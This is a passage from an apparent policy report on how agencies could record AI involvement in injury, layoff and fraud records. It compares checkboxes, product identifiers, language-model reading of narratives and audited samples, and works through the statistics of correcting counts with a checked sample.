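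It would be better for the supervisor to record only whether AI was absent, present or unknown, and for trained investigators to judge causes in the most serious cases. Even specialists struggle to judge AI's causal role, and the Agent Incident Registry's coders marked nearly a quarter of their judgments about it as debatable. Deciding between "contributed" and "main cause" can also take time. If it took half an hour for each of the 2.4 million injury reports, the total would be 1.2 million hours a year, or about 600 full-time jobs.

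An "unknown" option is worth having, even though busy people may choose it just to save time. If 60% of reports from one industry are marked "unknown", officials can see that its low count of AI incidents means little. Without the option, those reports would look like incidents that didn't involve AI.

#### A product and version identifier

An identifier lets people report an incident without knowing what AI is. They copy or scan a number from the cart, car or medical device, and a computer looks it up in a register that records whether the product uses AI and for what. NHTSA could already do much of this with vehicle identification numbers, although the number alone wouldn't show whether the automation was switched on.

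This design also works best when definitions change. If officials decide in 2030 that a certain kind of route-planning software no longer counts as AI, they can change the register and recalculate the figures for every earlier year. A ticked box can't be reinterpreted this way, because nobody knows what the person who ticked it had in mind.

Identifiers depend on a register that someone keeps up to date. The FDA's list of AI devices is incomplete even though manufacturers need the agency's permission to sell most of them. No comparable list exists for warehouse equipment or hiring software, and companies that build their own tools may not want to register them. Identifiers are useless for most fraud because scammers won't disclose which tools they used, such as a voice cloner.

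Recording a product's name raises a more serious privacy problem than a checkbox for AI involvement. If only one hospital in a county uses a certain program, the program's name identifies the hospital and perhaps the patient. Statistical agencies can handle this by withholding small counts and giving researchers supervised access to the full data. Manufacturers may also object that a public count of incidents would put popular products at a disadvantage. This objection is fair when the counts are published alone, and publishing how much each product is used would address it.

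#### Machine reading of narratives

Language models can now search millions of written accounts for signs of AI involvement, with no extra work for the people who write them. They can also search old records, as was done with death certificates to find mentions of fentanyl. When definitions change, the agency can revise the model's instructions and run it on all the records again.

A model can't identify AI involvement that a report doesn't mention. It may also find AI where the report doesn't support it, for example by treating every "automatic door" as AI or classifying a "cart" in a modern warehouse as self-steering. The model should therefore quote the words that support its answer, so that a person can check them quickly, and should be able to answer "not stated".

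Agencies could improve injury narratives by adding a single prompt to the form, such as "Name any automated equipment or software in use." If a supervisor writes "ShelfBot 3," a coder can look up the product, and the supervisor doesn't have to judge whether it involves AI. The prompt is probably a better addition than a checkbox, since people who have a box to tick may write less. Narratives often contain names and medical details, so an agency that sends them to an outside AI company would need strict rules about what the company may keep.

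#### Surveys and audited samples

An agency that wants only a reliable total doesn't need AI information on every record. It can draw a random sample and investigate each case by calling the employer, examining a voicemail or asking for a machine's logs. Spending two hours on each of 2,000 cases would take 4,000 hours, a tenth of the time employers would spend if every injury report took one minute longer.

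Confidential surveys also reduce the incentive to hide AI, though employers may still not trust the promise of confidentiality. Investigators could look for other evidence, such as statements to investors. According to the National Law Review, Oracle said in a June 2026 filing that adopting AI had led to reductions in its workforce, which had fallen by about 21,000 in a year. If a company told investors this but reported no AI-related job losses to the state, investigators could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

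A sample misses most individual cases. A safety engineer who wants to read about every injury from one model of cart would find few or none in it. Samples also give poor estimates for small groups. If 60 of 2,000 sampled cases involve AI, the 50 states average about one each. Agencies that want to both count cases and learn from individual ones will need a sample alongside one of the other designs.

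### Correcting a count with a checked sample

A checked sample can also reveal how often a tag is wrong, and an analyst can use this to correct the count. The tagged share has two parts, the AI-involved records that carry the tag and the other records that carry it by mistake:

tagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

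true share = (tagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example, 21,700 of 1,000,000 records carried the tag, or 2.17%. The sensitivity was 40% and the false-positive rate 1%, so the true share is:

(2.17% − 1%) ÷ (40% − 1%) = 1.17% ÷ 39% = 3%

This recovers the right answer, 30,000 records, from a tag that missed most of them. But it does so only because the error rates are exactly right. The same 2.17% can give very different results:

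| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 1% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 1% | 29.3% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 2.5% | −0.9% |

The estimates are unstable when sensitivity is low because the formula divides by a very small number. At a sensitivity of 5%, each change of 0.1 percentage points in the tagged share changes the estimate by 2.5 points. The last row gives a negative share, which is impossible, so the assumed false-positive rate must be too high. Small errors in that rate matter a great deal when AI involvement is rare, because nearly half of the tagged records in this example are false positives.

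#### How large the sample has to be

Suppose investigators check 2,000 randomly chosen records and correctly determine which ones involved AI. They should find about 60, of which about 24 carry the tag. That gives a sensitivity of 40%, but with only 60 cases the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 53%. The corrected share could then be from 2.3% to 4.2%, even if the false-positive rate were known exactly.

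The investigators could also ignore the tag. They found AI in 60 of 2,000 records, or 3%, with an interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%. This estimate is slightly more precise than the corrected count and much simpler. A poor tag therefore does very little to improve the estimate of a national total in a year when the agency has checked a random sample.

The formula is more useful for records that nobody has checked, such as those of the following year, but the analyst then has to assume that the error rates stayed the same. In the earlier example, a rise in sensitivity from 40% to 60% lifted the tagged share to 2.77% with no change in AI involvement. An analyst who still used 40% would estimate the true share at 4.5% and report that AI involvement had grown by half. Error rates can also differ from place to place, as they did for the pregnancy checkbox, so rates estimated from a sample in Ohio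 may not apply in Texas.

All of this assumes that investigators can find out whether AI was involved. They often can for a device whose logs still exist, but for a scam email they may be no better at detecting AI than the victim was. If they miss half of the AI cases, the corrected figure will be too low, however many records they check. An agency should therefore publish the share of sampled cases that investigators could not resolve, and show what the total would be if all of those cases had involved AI and if none had.

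### When nearly every record involves AI

Perhaps the best objection to an AI tag is that it will soon apply to every incident. If every cart, phone and claims department uses AI, the tag won't distinguish one incident from another. Counts of injuries involving electricity, for example, don't include every accident that happens in a lit room.

A yes/no box for AI involvement is not a good long-term solution, but it may be worth having now, while some warehouses use AI-steered carts and others don't, because researchers can compare the two. They won't be able to once the last ordinary carts are gone. An agency could add the box for a fixed period and then review it, much as California set its report on AI and hiring to expire in 2029.

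The other designs can stay useful by recording something narrower than whether AI was present. If all carts use AI, a safety inspector will want to know whether one model injures more people than another, or whether injuries rose after an update, and can use an identifier to check. A graded field still lets officials separate cases in which the software made the decisive mistake from cases in which it was merely running. For layoffs, the useful comparison may be between firms that let software handle whole claims and firms that use it only to draft letters. Surveys would then have to ask about tasks, because every firm would answer "do you use AI?" the same way.
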